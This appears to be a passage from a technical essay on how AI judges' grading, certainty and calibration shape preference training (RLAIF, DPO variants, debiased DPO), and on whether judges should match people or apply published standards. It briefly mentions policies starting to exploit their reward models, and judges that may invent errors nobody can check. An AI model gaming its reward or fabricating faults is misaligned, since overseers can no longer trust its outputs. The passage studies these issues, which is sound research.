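Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², so if the only problem is uniform compression, a developer can rescale the grades. Rescaling can't help if the judge's grades vary between prompts instead of between responses to the same prompt. Suppose people and a judge grade three responses to each of two prompts:

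| Grader | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Variance of all six grades | Average variance within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge | 8, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 9 | 0 |

Training compares responses to the same prompt, and the judge gives those responses the same grade, even though its spread ratio of 1.22 over all six responses makes it appear to use more of the scale than people do. The spread ratios from Mukherjee and colleagues' data also pool answers to different questions, so they don't show how strong a learning signal those judges would provide.

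Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can work well for one starting policy and badly for another. A judge could therefore give clearly different grades to a weak policy's responses, then give nearly the same high grade to almost all of the policy's responses once it improves.

### Which mismatches survive training

The table compares each algorithm's result with the result human grades would have produced. "Correctable" means a developer can repair the difference by changing β or rescaling the grades. "Damaging" means neither change can repair it, although a better grading procedure might. The last column covers both DPO and a Bradley–Terry reward model used with a KL penalty.

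| Mismatch | Scores with a KL penalty | Scores with GRPO | Scores with best-of-n | Pair labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every grade is higher by the same amount, with room left on the scale | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| All gaps shrink by the same factor, without ties | Correctable: lower β | Harmless, unless noise dominates | Harmless | Harmless with hard labels |
| Gaps shrink more on some prompts than on others | Correctable: rescale each prompt's grades | Harmless, unless noise dominates | Harmless | Harmless with hard labels |
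| The order is right but the spacing differs | Correctable: fit a curve to human grades | Correctable: fit a curve to human grades | Harmless | Harmless with hard labels |
| Responses that people distinguish get the same grade | Damaging | Damaging | Damaging | Damaging |
| Soft labels exaggerate every reward gap by the same factor | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Correctable: raise β |
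| Labels are near-certain whether people split 60/40 or 90/10 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Damaging, though IPO limits the effect |
| The judge ranks responses differently from people | Damaging | Damaging | Damaging | Damaging |

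## Training experiments with raw, softened and corrected AI grades

To test whether the distribution of AI grades affects training, an experiment should keep the judge's verdicts fixed and change only how certain they are or how far apart the grades are. Most training experiments with AI grades change more than that because researchers designed them to answer other questions, such as whether AI labels can replace human ones.

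### The clamp in Constitutional AI

In their 2022 Constitutional AI work, Anthropic's researchers found that the AI judge's labels were overconfident when it wrote out its reasoning first, so they clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They reported that the trained models gave more extreme responses without the clamp.

A clamp never changes which response wins, so this comparison separates the effect of the label distribution's shape from that of accuracy. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, it cuts the reward gap for a label of 0.99 from 4.60 to 0.41. But every label above 0.6 becomes 0.6, which is right for a pair that splits people 60/40 but understates agreement when 90% of them prefer the same response. If nearly all the labels were close to certainty, the clamp shrank most gaps by a broadly similar factor, much as raising β would have. In that case, the improvement could have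 come from a stronger pull towards the reference policy rather than from more realistic labels.

### RLAIF against RLHF

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of AI and human labels. They trained one reward model on AI labels and another on human labels, used each model to train a copy of PaLM 2 XS, and had people evaluate the results on three tasks. The table shows how often people preferred the trained policy to the starting model for summaries and helpful dialogue, and how many responses they rated harmless for harmless dialogue.

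| Task | Reward model's accuracy on human choices (human / AI labels) | Result for the policy (human / AI labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3 / 74.2% | 73 / 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0 / 67.8% | 64 / 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1 / 69.7% | 76 / 88% |

When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from a tie. The summaries from the policy trained on AI labels were slightly longer, and adjusting for length lowered the 50% to 47%. On harmless dialogue, that policy did clearly better (the starting model scored 64%).

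These results don't isolate the effect of the grade distribution's shape. The AI labels were soft and the human labels were hard, but they also came from different graders, and the AI reward models were less accurate on all three tasks. A benefit from soft labels and a loss from lower accuracy could have offset each other, leaving the win rates unchanged.

A smaller experiment in the same study has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues trained two policies to write summaries, using labels from the same judge but a different prompt for each policy. One prompt asked only which summary was better, while the other gave detailed instructions and asked for written reasoning. The labels matched human choices 76.1% of the time with the simple prompt and 78.0% with the detailed one. People preferred the policy from the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons (55% after adjusting for length). Lee and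 colleagues suggest that small gains in label accuracy may noticeably improve the policy.

But written reasoning usually makes a judge's grades more confident, so the distribution of labels probably differed in shape too. The better policy also came from the less accurate reward model, with 74.2% accuracy for the detailed prompt and 77.9% for the simple one. Wider reward gaps could explain this, since Razin and colleagues found that reward variance affects how fast a policy improves, but nobody has reported the variance for these two reward models.

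Soft labels may also explain how a poor judge produced a decent policy. PaLM 2 XS's labels for summaries matched human choices only 62.7% of the time, yet people preferred the policy trained on them to the starting model in 68% of comparisons, against 71% with the much larger judge. The small judge had a strong position bias, so averaging over both orders of the summaries pushed many of its labels towards 0.5, where they barely affect the reward model. With hard labels, the same pairs would have been labelled almost at random and given full weight in training. A run with hard labels from the same judge would test this explanation.

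Using the small judge's scores directly as rewards worked even better. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from training on its pair labels 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. The gain could come from using scores instead of choices, or from removing the reward model, which goes out of date as the policy changes.

### What equal win rates can hide

The ties don't show that the distribution of grades is unimportant, partly because Lee and colleagues set the KL penalty very low. At their setting, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e^(19d), where d is the reward gap. If the reference policy is evenly split, the optimal policy writes A more than 99.9% of the time whether the label is 0.6 or 0.99. Training may stop well short of that optimum, but a difference in certainty had little room to affect the results.

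From each training run, the researchers took four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare each one's responses with the starting model's, and read about a dozen examples before choosing one checkpoint. This is a sensible way to get a good policy, but it may also have hidden differences in how quickly the runs improved or how soon they started to exploit their reward models.

Win rates are also a poor measure of whether a policy preserves minority preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. One policy always writes A, and another writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Both write A in 60% of comparisons, which people would split evenly. In the other 40%, people prefer the first policy's response 60% of the time. Its overall win rate is

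0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54.

The policy that never gives the minority what it wants therefore wins slightly more often. Researchers would need about 1,200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, and if they did, they would probably conclude that this policy was better. A few dozen samples would be enough to tell the policies apart by counting how often each one writes B.

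When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details where the other didn't, and that the policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But the differences in accuracy, coverage and coherence weren't significant in a blind ranking of 70 examples.

### Soft labels as targets and as weights

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses soft labels from a large PaLM 2 model, obtained with the same method as Lee and colleagues, and hard labels made from the same probabilities, so both kinds of label always favour the same response.

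On popular preference datasets, most of the judge's labels fell between 0.95 and 1, where soft and hard labels are nearly the same. To get less certain labels, the researchers built new datasets that paired good existing responses with ones from PaLM 2. One of them, Plasma Plan, contains about 60,000 pairs of step-by-step plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a movie.

They compared three ways to train a policy on these pairs:

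- *DPO* uses only the winner.
- *Conservative DPO* uses the soft label as a target. If the label is 0.6, training stops favouring A once the policy's implied preference for A reaches 0.6.
- *Geometric DPO* uses the soft label as a weight. It multiplies the policy's implied reward gap by 2p − 1, which is 0 for a label of 0.5, 0.2 for 0.6 and 0.9 for 0.95.

With the same β, conservative and geometric DPO start out identically, because each initially pushes towards A with a strength proportional to p − 0.5. But conservative DPO stops once the model's implied preference matches the label, while geometric DPO keeps pushing towards A for any label above 0.5. With enough training, geometric DPO would turn a 60/40 preference into near-certainty, just as DPO does.

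The table shows the results on Plasma Plan, where the large PaLM 2 model again judged each policy's plans against plans from PaLM 2 and GPT-4. A policy "wins" when the judge gives its plan a probability of at least 0.5, and the second figure in each cell is the average probability.

| Training | Against PaLM 2: wins / average probability | Against GPT-4: wins / average probability |
|---|---|---|
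| None (starting model) | 47.7 / 48.9% | 24.5 / 39.9% |
| DPO | 83.2 / 63.9% | 66.2 / 54.3% |
| Conservative DPO | 76.0 / 60.3% | 35.7 / 45.5% |
| Geometric DPO | 85.5 / 64.8% | 72.4 / 55.9% |

Softening the labels therefore made a large difference to the policy, even though no verdict changed. The size of that difference depends heavily on how it is measured. Against GPT-4, DPO beat conservative DPO by 31 points in wins but by only 9 points in average probability. Many of the judge's preferences were evidently slight, and the win rate counts a slight preference as a full win.

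The evaluation favours hard labels in two ways, so the table does not show that soft targets are bad for training. First, the policies wrote their plans at a temperature of 0, so a policy that had preserved a 60/40 split would have produced only the more likely side. Second, the judge that scored the plans had also supplied the training labels, so a policy scored well by moving as far as possible towards that judge's preferences, even if 40% of people would have objected.

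The researchers similarly argue that conservative DPO models preferences accurately, but that writing good text is a different goal because it requires the most likely response to be a good one. In support, they measured how well each policy's implied preferences predicted the judge's choices. DPO got 94.0% right on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6% on pairs that included GPT-4's plans. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy, even though its plans won less often.

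The strength of the KL penalty, β, may also matter. Training on soft labels produces smaller reward gaps than training on hard ones, so it should need a lower β to move the policy equally far. The researchers found that DPO worked best at a β of 0.1 and geometric DPO at 0.3. If they ran conservative DPO at a β suited to hard labels, a lower β would remove part of its deficit.

Soft targets did worse on some datasets but not all. On summaries and harmless dialogue, conservative DPO and DPO scored within half a point of each other against PaLM 2. With softened labels, the IPO policy won more often on two of the six datasets and less often on four.

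Geometric DPO needs no human grades, but it uses the judge's probabilities without correcting them. It can keep near-ties from influencing the policy as much as clear preferences do, which helps when the judge's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. It does almost nothing to offset overconfidence when a judge gives 0.99 where people split 60/40, because that label gets a weight of 0.98.

### Training judges on several votes per item

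Correcting an overconfident judge requires data on how people's labels are distributed. Chen and colleagues get this data from items that several people have labelled. They penalise the judge for the KL divergence between the human distribution and its own, and add a smaller penalty for missing the most common human label.

A handful of votes is a rough estimate of a population's opinion, so they also use *adversarial training*. Before each update, they search the distributions close to the human votes for the one the judge fits worst, and train the judge on that one instead.

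The next table shows how much each part contributes for one judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The figures measure divergence from the human distribution, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Human labels per item | Trained on the most common label | Trained on the distribution | With adversarial training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 5 | 0.742 | 0.271 | 0.243 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 5 | 0.715 | 0.334 | 0.324 |
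| SummEval (summaries) | Several | 0.743 | 0.639 | 0.525 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot responses) | At least 1 | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.675 |

With five labels per item, learning from the distribution more than halved the divergence. It made almost no difference on MT-Bench, the only dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. Where an item has one label, the distribution gives that label a probability of 1, so it contains the same information as the most common label. The whole gain on MT-Bench came from adversarial training, probably because it stops the judge from becoming too certain based on one vote.

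On MT-Bench, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 63.0% with the most common label to 63.6% with the full method. Because the two judges have nearly the same accuracy but very different certainty, training a policy with each could test whether the shape of the grade distribution matters. Chen and colleagues trained only judges, so their results show that the mismatch can be reduced in the judge, but not what a policy would gain.

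### Learning a distribution from single votes

Most preference datasets have one label per pair. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, show that a judge can learn probabilities from such data. The judge writes down a probability p that response B is better, and training rewards it with

1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the one available vote went to B and 0 if it went to A. This is one minus the squared error, so no answer earns more on average than the true share of people who prefer B. The judge therefore has a reason to report that share even though it never sees more than one vote on a pair.

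Li and colleagues compared this single-vote method with supervised training on pairs that had ten votes each. The first used 50,000 pairs and the second used 5,000, so both needed 50,000 votes. They also tested *temperature scaling*, which divides a judge's log-odds by one number chosen to fit held-out votes. The table gives results for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the vote share.

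| Method | Typical error | Agreement with the majority | Same verdict after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token probabilities | 34 points | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 29 points | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Supervised, ten votes per pair | 31 points | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, one vote per pair | 28 points | 87.1% | 89.3% |

Temperature scaling matched the vote shares nearly as well as the best method, and better than supervised training on ten votes per pair. It also had the lowest calibration error of the methods tested on Gemma, although the paper claims that the new methods did best on every measure. But like any rescaling, it can't reorder responses, and it changed no verdicts. Retraining can change the order, but not always for the better. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues' training widened the spread of judges' grades but hardly brought them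 closer to people's.

The advantage of single votes suggests that, on a limited budget, a judge can learn more from ten pairs with one vote each than from one pair with ten votes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of pairs. However, the two methods also used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data.

Even the best judge was typically off by 28 percentage points. Some of this error is noise, because the vote shares come from only ten votes, but that noise alone would produce a typical error of at most 16 points.

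The votes came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people, so the judge learned how Gemini's personas divide. The researchers tested the judges on 1,000 pairs that three people had labelled. The single-vote version of Gemma matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. That test measures only accuracy, so it remains unknown whether the judge's probabilities match the way real people split. The effect on a policy is also unknown.

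### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A developer can also leave the judge alone and correct its labels statistically. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, assume a large set of pairs with AI labels and a smaller set with both an AI label and one human label. Their main method, *debiased DPO*, minimises

loss on the large set with AI labels − (loss on the small set with AI labels − loss on the small set with human labels).

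The part in brackets estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss.

The 60/40 example shows why this works. The DPO loss is linear in the label, so subtracting losses has the same effect as subtracting labels. Suppose that on a certain kind of pair, 60% of people choose A and the judge chooses A 99% of the time. The correction gives

0.99 − (0.99 − 0.60) = 0.60,

and the policy trains as if the label were 0.60. If only 30% of people chose A, the same calculation would give 0.30 and reverse the judge's preference. The method can therefore repair both false certainty and a wrong ranking, with one human label per pair. If a different model wrote the responses in the human-labelled set, the method reweights those pairs to resemble the large set.

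Simply mixing AI labels with human ones brought no visible benefit when Lee and colleagues tried it on summaries. The policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the one trained on human labels alone, and the difference wasn't significant.

The correction relies on the policy treating similar pairs alike. When the human and the judge disagree on a single pair, the bracketed part pushes the policy towards the human's choice with the same force however far the policy has already moved. In ordinary DPO, the push weakens as the policy moves. A policy that memorised individual pairs could therefore drift without limit under the correction. The researchers' guarantee excludes this by assuming that the set of possible policies isn't too complex, which may be a strong assumption for a large language model.

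The theory also implies that fewer human labels are needed when the judge agrees with people more often. The error from the human sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is how often the judge and the human disagree. If they disagree on 22% of pairs, n labels reduce this error as much as about 4.5n labels would if they disagreed on every pair. The benefit is smaller on divisive questions, because even a judge that always picks the majority's choice will often disagree with a random person.

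To test the method, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of a set of reference labels to imitate a biased judge, then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. In one task, they trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using reference labels from GPT-4o-mini instead of people. A separate classifier measured how positive the continuations were.

| Training | Average positivity (0 to 1) | Wins against the starting model |
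|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.466 | – |
| DPO on the mixed labels | 0.885 | 83.9% |
| Debiased DPO | 0.975 | 93.3% |
| DPO on all the correct labels | 0.988 | 96.1% |

Debiased DPO recovered about three quarters of the wins lost because of the bad labels. The researchers report that it also beat DPO on mixed labels at writing summaries, where the reference labels came from people.

But random flips are a strange imitation of an AI judge. If a share p of reference labels favours A, flipping 40% of them changes the share to

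0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

Flipping 40% of the labels at random turns a unanimous preference into a 60% preference, and a 60% preference into 52%. This keeps every majority but moves every share towards an even split. A developer who knew the flip rate could undo this compression with a simple formula and no human labels. Real AI judges, by contrast, tend to be consistent and to lean the same way on the same kind of pair. The experiment therefore tests recovery from noise and compressed preferences, but not from false certainty or a different ranking, the faults that most need a human sample to correct.

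A more convincing test would use labels from an actual judge, with its usual bias toward length or confident tone, and check whether the correction removes that bias from the policy.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains the same policy on judges that choose the same winners with different degrees of certainty and then has people evaluate the results. The comparison of DPO with conservative DPO comes closest, but an AI judge both supplied the labels and scored the policies. Razin and colleagues shrank the gaps between rewards without changing the order of the responses, but their "true" reward was another model. In the small DPO experiment from *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, the new grading procedure changed the judges' rankings as well as their agreement.

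Researchers could test directly whether the certainty of the labels matters by collecting ten human votes on each of 5,000 pairs of responses and keeping the pairs on which an AI judge picks the majority's choice. They would then train one copy of a policy on the judge's probabilities and another on the human vote shares. Both sets of labels would favour the same response in every pair, so any difference between the policies would come from the certainty of the labels. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human preference, the votes would cost at least $50,000, which is small by the standards of model training.

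A third copy could train on the judge's probabilities after temperature scaling. If it matched the copy trained on human shares, developers could correct a judge by fitting one number, the temperature, to a modest sample of votes. If it didn't, the problem would be that the judge can't distinguish pairs that split people 60/40 from pairs that split them 90/10, which adjusting the temperature can't fix.

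Each copy would need its own search over β, because otherwise the researchers could mistake a difference in training strength for a difference in the labels. They should also sample many responses per prompt at a temperature of 1 and count how often each policy gives the answer that a minority prefers. If they measured only a win rate, they could easily miss the effect or count it as an improvement, for the reasons given in the 54% example.

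## Whether a judge ought to grade as people do

Such an experiment could show that a judge's certainty changes a policy, but not which resulting policy is better. That depends on what the judge is for. If it stands in for people, any departure from their grades is an error, but if it applies a written standard, it should sometimes disagree with people who apply their own. A third view is that a judge should match people on questions of value and follow the evidence on questions of fact.

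### The judge as a stand-in

The case for calling the mismatch a defect has three steps:

1. Developers train on human grades because they want a model that behaves as people would like.
2. They replace the people with a judge because it is cheaper, not because they want different grades.
3. A cheaper substitute should give the same results as the original, so wherever the judge departs from people, the judge is wrong.

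Xia and colleagues take roughly this view. They describe AI feedback as biased, and their correction treats human labels as the truth. Aroyo, Welty and Plank want to keep rater disagreement as information, which is a reason to extend the argument from how responses are ranked to how grades are distributed. By that reasoning, a judge that gives 0.99 where people split 60/40 is wrong even though it picked the majority's response, because the views of the 40% almost vanish from the training data.

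The main objection to a judge that grades as people do is that human grades have many flaws nobody would want it to copy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors when a model wrote assertively, and that overall preference scores gave too little weight to accuracy. Some raters also have no preference until asked for one. A judge that matched human grades perfectly would pass all of this on to the policy.

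Defenders can reply that the judge should match the grades people would give if they had a clear question, enough time and the relevant facts. This is reasonable, but it changes the original claim, which was that the judge should match the graders a developer would otherwise have hired, who are often in a hurry. Large datasets of considered grades barely exist, so when a judge's grades differ from hurried ones, it is hard to tell whether they are closer to the considered grades or further from them.

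The objection doesn't remove the worry about minorities, though. More time and better information might win over some of the 40% who prefer B, but we shouldn't assume that nearly all of them would switch. Until someone shows that they would, 0.99 is a bad estimate of the share of people who want A.

### The judge as an examiner

An examiner grades an essay by applying a marking scheme, not by predicting what the public would think of it, and people who haven't read the scheme will often disagree with the grade. On one view, an AI judge should work the same way. A developer may decide how its model should behave and publish the rules. Raters who don't know the rules, or don't accept them, will grade differently from a judge that applies them correctly, so the difference isn't evidence of a fault in the judge.

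OpenAI's 2024 work on *rule-based rewards* is an early example. A language model estimated the probability that each of several simple statements was true of a response, such as that it contained a short apology or was judgemental towards the user. The researchers added a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary reward model's score. They did this partly because some human labels were flawed. On requests involving self-harm, some annotators had favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. A judge that matched those annotators would have repeated the mistake.

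A probability of 0.99 is also less troubling here. If the rule calls for a short apology and the response plainly contains one, the judge should be nearly certain that the response complies, even if 40% of people would have preferred no apology.

In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) defend a mismatch between AI judges and people on slightly different grounds. They trained small models to write as people do in particular settings, such as casual chat or a search query. Human raters gave the highest marks to their most elaborate method, HDPO, which adds to DPO a penalty for straying from human writing. Of two AI judges, Llama 3.3 70B rated HDPO close to ordinary supervised training, while Qwen3-30B rated it much lower. The researchers suggest this reflects "a calibration mismatch rather than judge failure", because judges may favour a familiar assistant style, or responses that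 resemble one reference answer, when other responses are equally valid.

They didn't test this explanation, and "calibration" seems the wrong word. A judge that favours a familiar style is weighting the criteria differently or relying on a cue that people may not endorse, rather than using the scale differently. The instructions could be partly responsible, since the judges had to grade resemblance to the reference as one of eight qualities, while people graded other things, such as usefulness, naturalness and how well a response suited its setting. But both judges had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why the judges differed from each other.

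Qwen's low scores for HDPO's faithfulness to the human distribution of responses may have been partly justified. On the study's statistical measure of faithfulness, HDPO did worse than ordinary supervised training for all four models in both languages. Attributing Qwen's low scores to a difference in standards would have missed this.

### What shows that a standard was applied well?

If disagreement with people no longer counts against a judge, there has to be another way to tell when it is wrong. Publishing the rules isn't enough, because somebody still has to interpret them. OpenAI says that its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, is in theory all that a grader needs to test whether a model complies. But the company found that the grader was more accurate when it also had a short note, written or checked by a person, on what compliance meant for each prompt.

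Judges can also lack the knowledge to apply a standard that everyone accepts. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 1,200 responses to questions in maths, reasoning and business. Three annotators with finance degrees, who had a human-written solution, marked each response as correct or incorrect. AI judges then graded the same responses with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with the human-written one. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement.

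| Judge | Questions it could answer: no reference | Questions it couldn't answer: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The last two columns also cover the questions the judge couldn't answer. On these, giving GPT-4o or Phi 4 its own reference answer barely helped, presumably because that answer was wrong too. The human reference largely solved the problem. Part of the gain may come from the annotators and the judge using the same solution, which would also make them repeat any error in it. However, experts had checked each of the new business solutions at least twice.

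This answers half of the objection well. A judge does need human grounding, but that can be a correct answer or an expert's ruling on whether a response broke a rule, and needn't be a sample of people's preferences. OpenAI's researchers did something similar with rule-based rewards when they tuned the grader's prompts on a small set of responses they had labelled by hand.

The other half of the objection is that a judge can apply a bad standard perfectly, and no answer key can show that a standard is worth applying. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Model Spec as a public reference point that people can critique and help improve. Publishing the rules is better than keeping them secret, but people can read a rule without accepting it, so somebody has to ask them whether they do.

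### Facts, values and mixtures of the two

A natural compromise is for a judge to grade as people do on some kinds of questions but not others. Xiao and colleagues take this approach, restricting their method for preserving divided preferences to prompts where the answer depends on opinion.

The argument is convincing for questions of fact. Even with the solutions in hand, Krumdick and colleagues' annotators were unanimous only 54% of the time, and in 13% of cases they reached no verdict. If two annotators mark a calculation as correct and one marks it as incorrect, someone has made a mistake, and a judge that reproduced the split would copy it. On a question of value, such as whether a blunt or a gentle response would serve a grieving user better, there may be no mistake, and the split is then the best available description of what people want.

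Many prompts mix questions of fact with questions of value. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a request for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. The approved response says that major medical bodies find the practice unscientific and link it to anxiety and depression. A judge can check that against the medical literature. The example also raises the value questions of whether the model should write a one-sided paragraph on request and whether it should add that the criticism isn't aimed at any religion.

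One way to handle such a prompt is to grade the parts separately, using evidence for the factual claims and people's views for the rest. But someone still has to decide how much each grade counts, such as how many points a response should lose for one wrong statistic if its tone is perfect, and the medical literature doesn't provide those weights. People also disagree about which questions are factual. Somebody who believes a conspiracy theory thinks the evidence supports it, so a developer who grades that topic by the evidence is taking a side, even if the parts are graded separately. I think the developer is usually right to do so.

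The compromise also has to account for judges that detect errors people miss. If a judge marks down a popular response because two of its figures appear to contradict each other, and they really do, differing from people's grades is an improvement. A fair comparison would then use grades from people who have looked at the alleged error. A fluent explanation could persuade them even if it is wrong, so an expert should check the specific claim, preferably without knowing which response the judge graded higher.

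This works only while somebody can check the judge's reasons. If a judge rejects a proof for a reason that no available mathematician can follow, nobody can tell whether it has found a real error or invented one. Its record on errors that people can check is some evidence, but Krumdick and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it too much. A judge that looks good on average can still be unreliable on the hardest questions, which are the ones nobody else can check.

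### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is the most useful case because it compared a judge applying a published standard with people applying their own standards, and OpenAI then had to decide what to do about the differences.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people could reasonably disagree about the ideal response. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. GPT-4o wrote one of the responses, and the other three represented different opinions about the best way to answer. The participants did not review the Model Spec. OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker" by giving the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the same four responses by how well they followed it.

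People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the participants agreed with each other. The ranker may also have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI says the model had previously learned from data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Running the ranker without the Spec, or with some of its rules reversed, would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

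OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the ranker's choices closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the preferences and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

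Both methods assume that the judge may have applied the standard correctly and that the standard should change. Neither the stand-in view nor the examiner view assumes this. However, the automated method can mistakenly change the Spec where the ranker had simply misread it.

The proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, reproduces the wording of one adopted change and the reasons for the two main refusals.

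| Proposed change | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted | Clarified a rule that already allowed general persuasion |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fitted OpenAI's existing intentions but needed more research and safeguards |

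These three decisions handle the mismatch differently. For broad political content, OpenAI accepted that its wording had been unclear. For erotica, it agreed with the participants in principle but postponed the change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reported in mid-October that OpenAI had said it would allow erotic content for adults. In the Model Spec of 27 October, however, OpenAI still restricted such content and said it was exploring how to permit it.

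OpenAI overruled people only on tailored political content, and its reason is worth taking seriously. A participant who sees one persuasive letter can judge its quality, but can't see what happens if a campaign orders a million of them, each written for a different voter. OpenAI gives a related reason in the October Spec, using the example of a parent of two young daughters who describes their own interests and asks the assistant to change their mind about a candidate. If the assistant complied, anyone could get the same material by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate, even though the request itself looks harmless. The harm comes from the rule the model follows across all its conversations, so nobody can find it by grading one response. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* likewise ban individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews them first.

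But a company can use this kind of argument to overrule people whenever it likes. The participants never had a chance to weigh it. They judged each behaviour in isolation, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the company didn't take its final proposals back to them. It could have shown half of them the argument about mass targeting and asked everyone again. If support for tailored content had collapsed among those who saw the argument, that would have shown that their original rankings were a poor guide to their considered views and that a judge was right to depart from them. If support had held up, that would have shown that the disagreement was about values and that OpenAI was imposing its own. The published results don't show which would have happened.

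### How strongly people hold their criteria

Rankings also leave out how much people care. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with further data from the same participants. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants saw six criteria that a response might meet and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

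As in the Pell Grant example, the majority and the average can point in opposite directions. If 60 people rate a criterion at 3 and 40 rate it at −8, most people want it, but its average rating is −1.4. A judge that matched the majority would reward responses that meet the criterion, while one that matched the average would penalise them. Neither judge clearly represents people better. The average reflects how strongly the minority objects, but using it means assuming that one person's −8 means the same as another's, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate.

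Hitzig and colleagues combine the ratings into a score for each response:

score = Σ (average rating × n^(1/4)) / highest achievable total,

where the sum covers the criteria that the response meets and n is the number of people who rated each one. This has some odd consequences. A criterion that half of the raters put at 10 and half at −10 contributes nothing, exactly like one that nobody cares about. And because only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, one participant's 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10 to the total, as much as an average of 5 from sixteen people (5 × 16^(1/4) = 10). The researchers present the formula as a prototype and published the raw ratings so that others could try alternatives.

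Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the list, with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes both a request to stick to the economics, with no moral commentary unless asked, and a request to point out patriarchal power dynamics. The short list keeps a point about gender equality and drops the request to stick to the economics. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in the sample. Developers can therefore drop a minority's views while writing the standard, before any judge grades a response.

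To test the scores, 982 people ranked responses to 140 of the prompts, comparing the crowd's original favourite with two rewrites of it, one meant to satisfy more of the criteria and one meant only to be clearer and more helpful. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of their choices, but the crowd as a whole preferred it in about 75% of pairs.

These figures fit together if people were quite divided. Let m be the average share of people who sided with the majority on a pair. If the score picks the majority's response 75% of the time, and does so equally often on close and lopsided pairs, it matches an individual's choice with probability

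0.75m + 0.25(1 − m) = 0.25 + 0.5m.

Setting this to 0.61 gives an m of about 0.72, so even a score that always picked the majority's response would match only about 72% of individual choices. No single ranking could close the remaining gap, because people disagree with each other. Hitzig and colleagues similarly say that for prompts with split preferences there may be "no single stable target to predict".

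### Three different demands

Part of the dispute comes from treating three demands on the grading process as one:

- The judge's grades should match the human distribution.
- The judge should be able to predict the human distribution when a developer asks for it.
- The policy's behaviour should reflect the human distribution.

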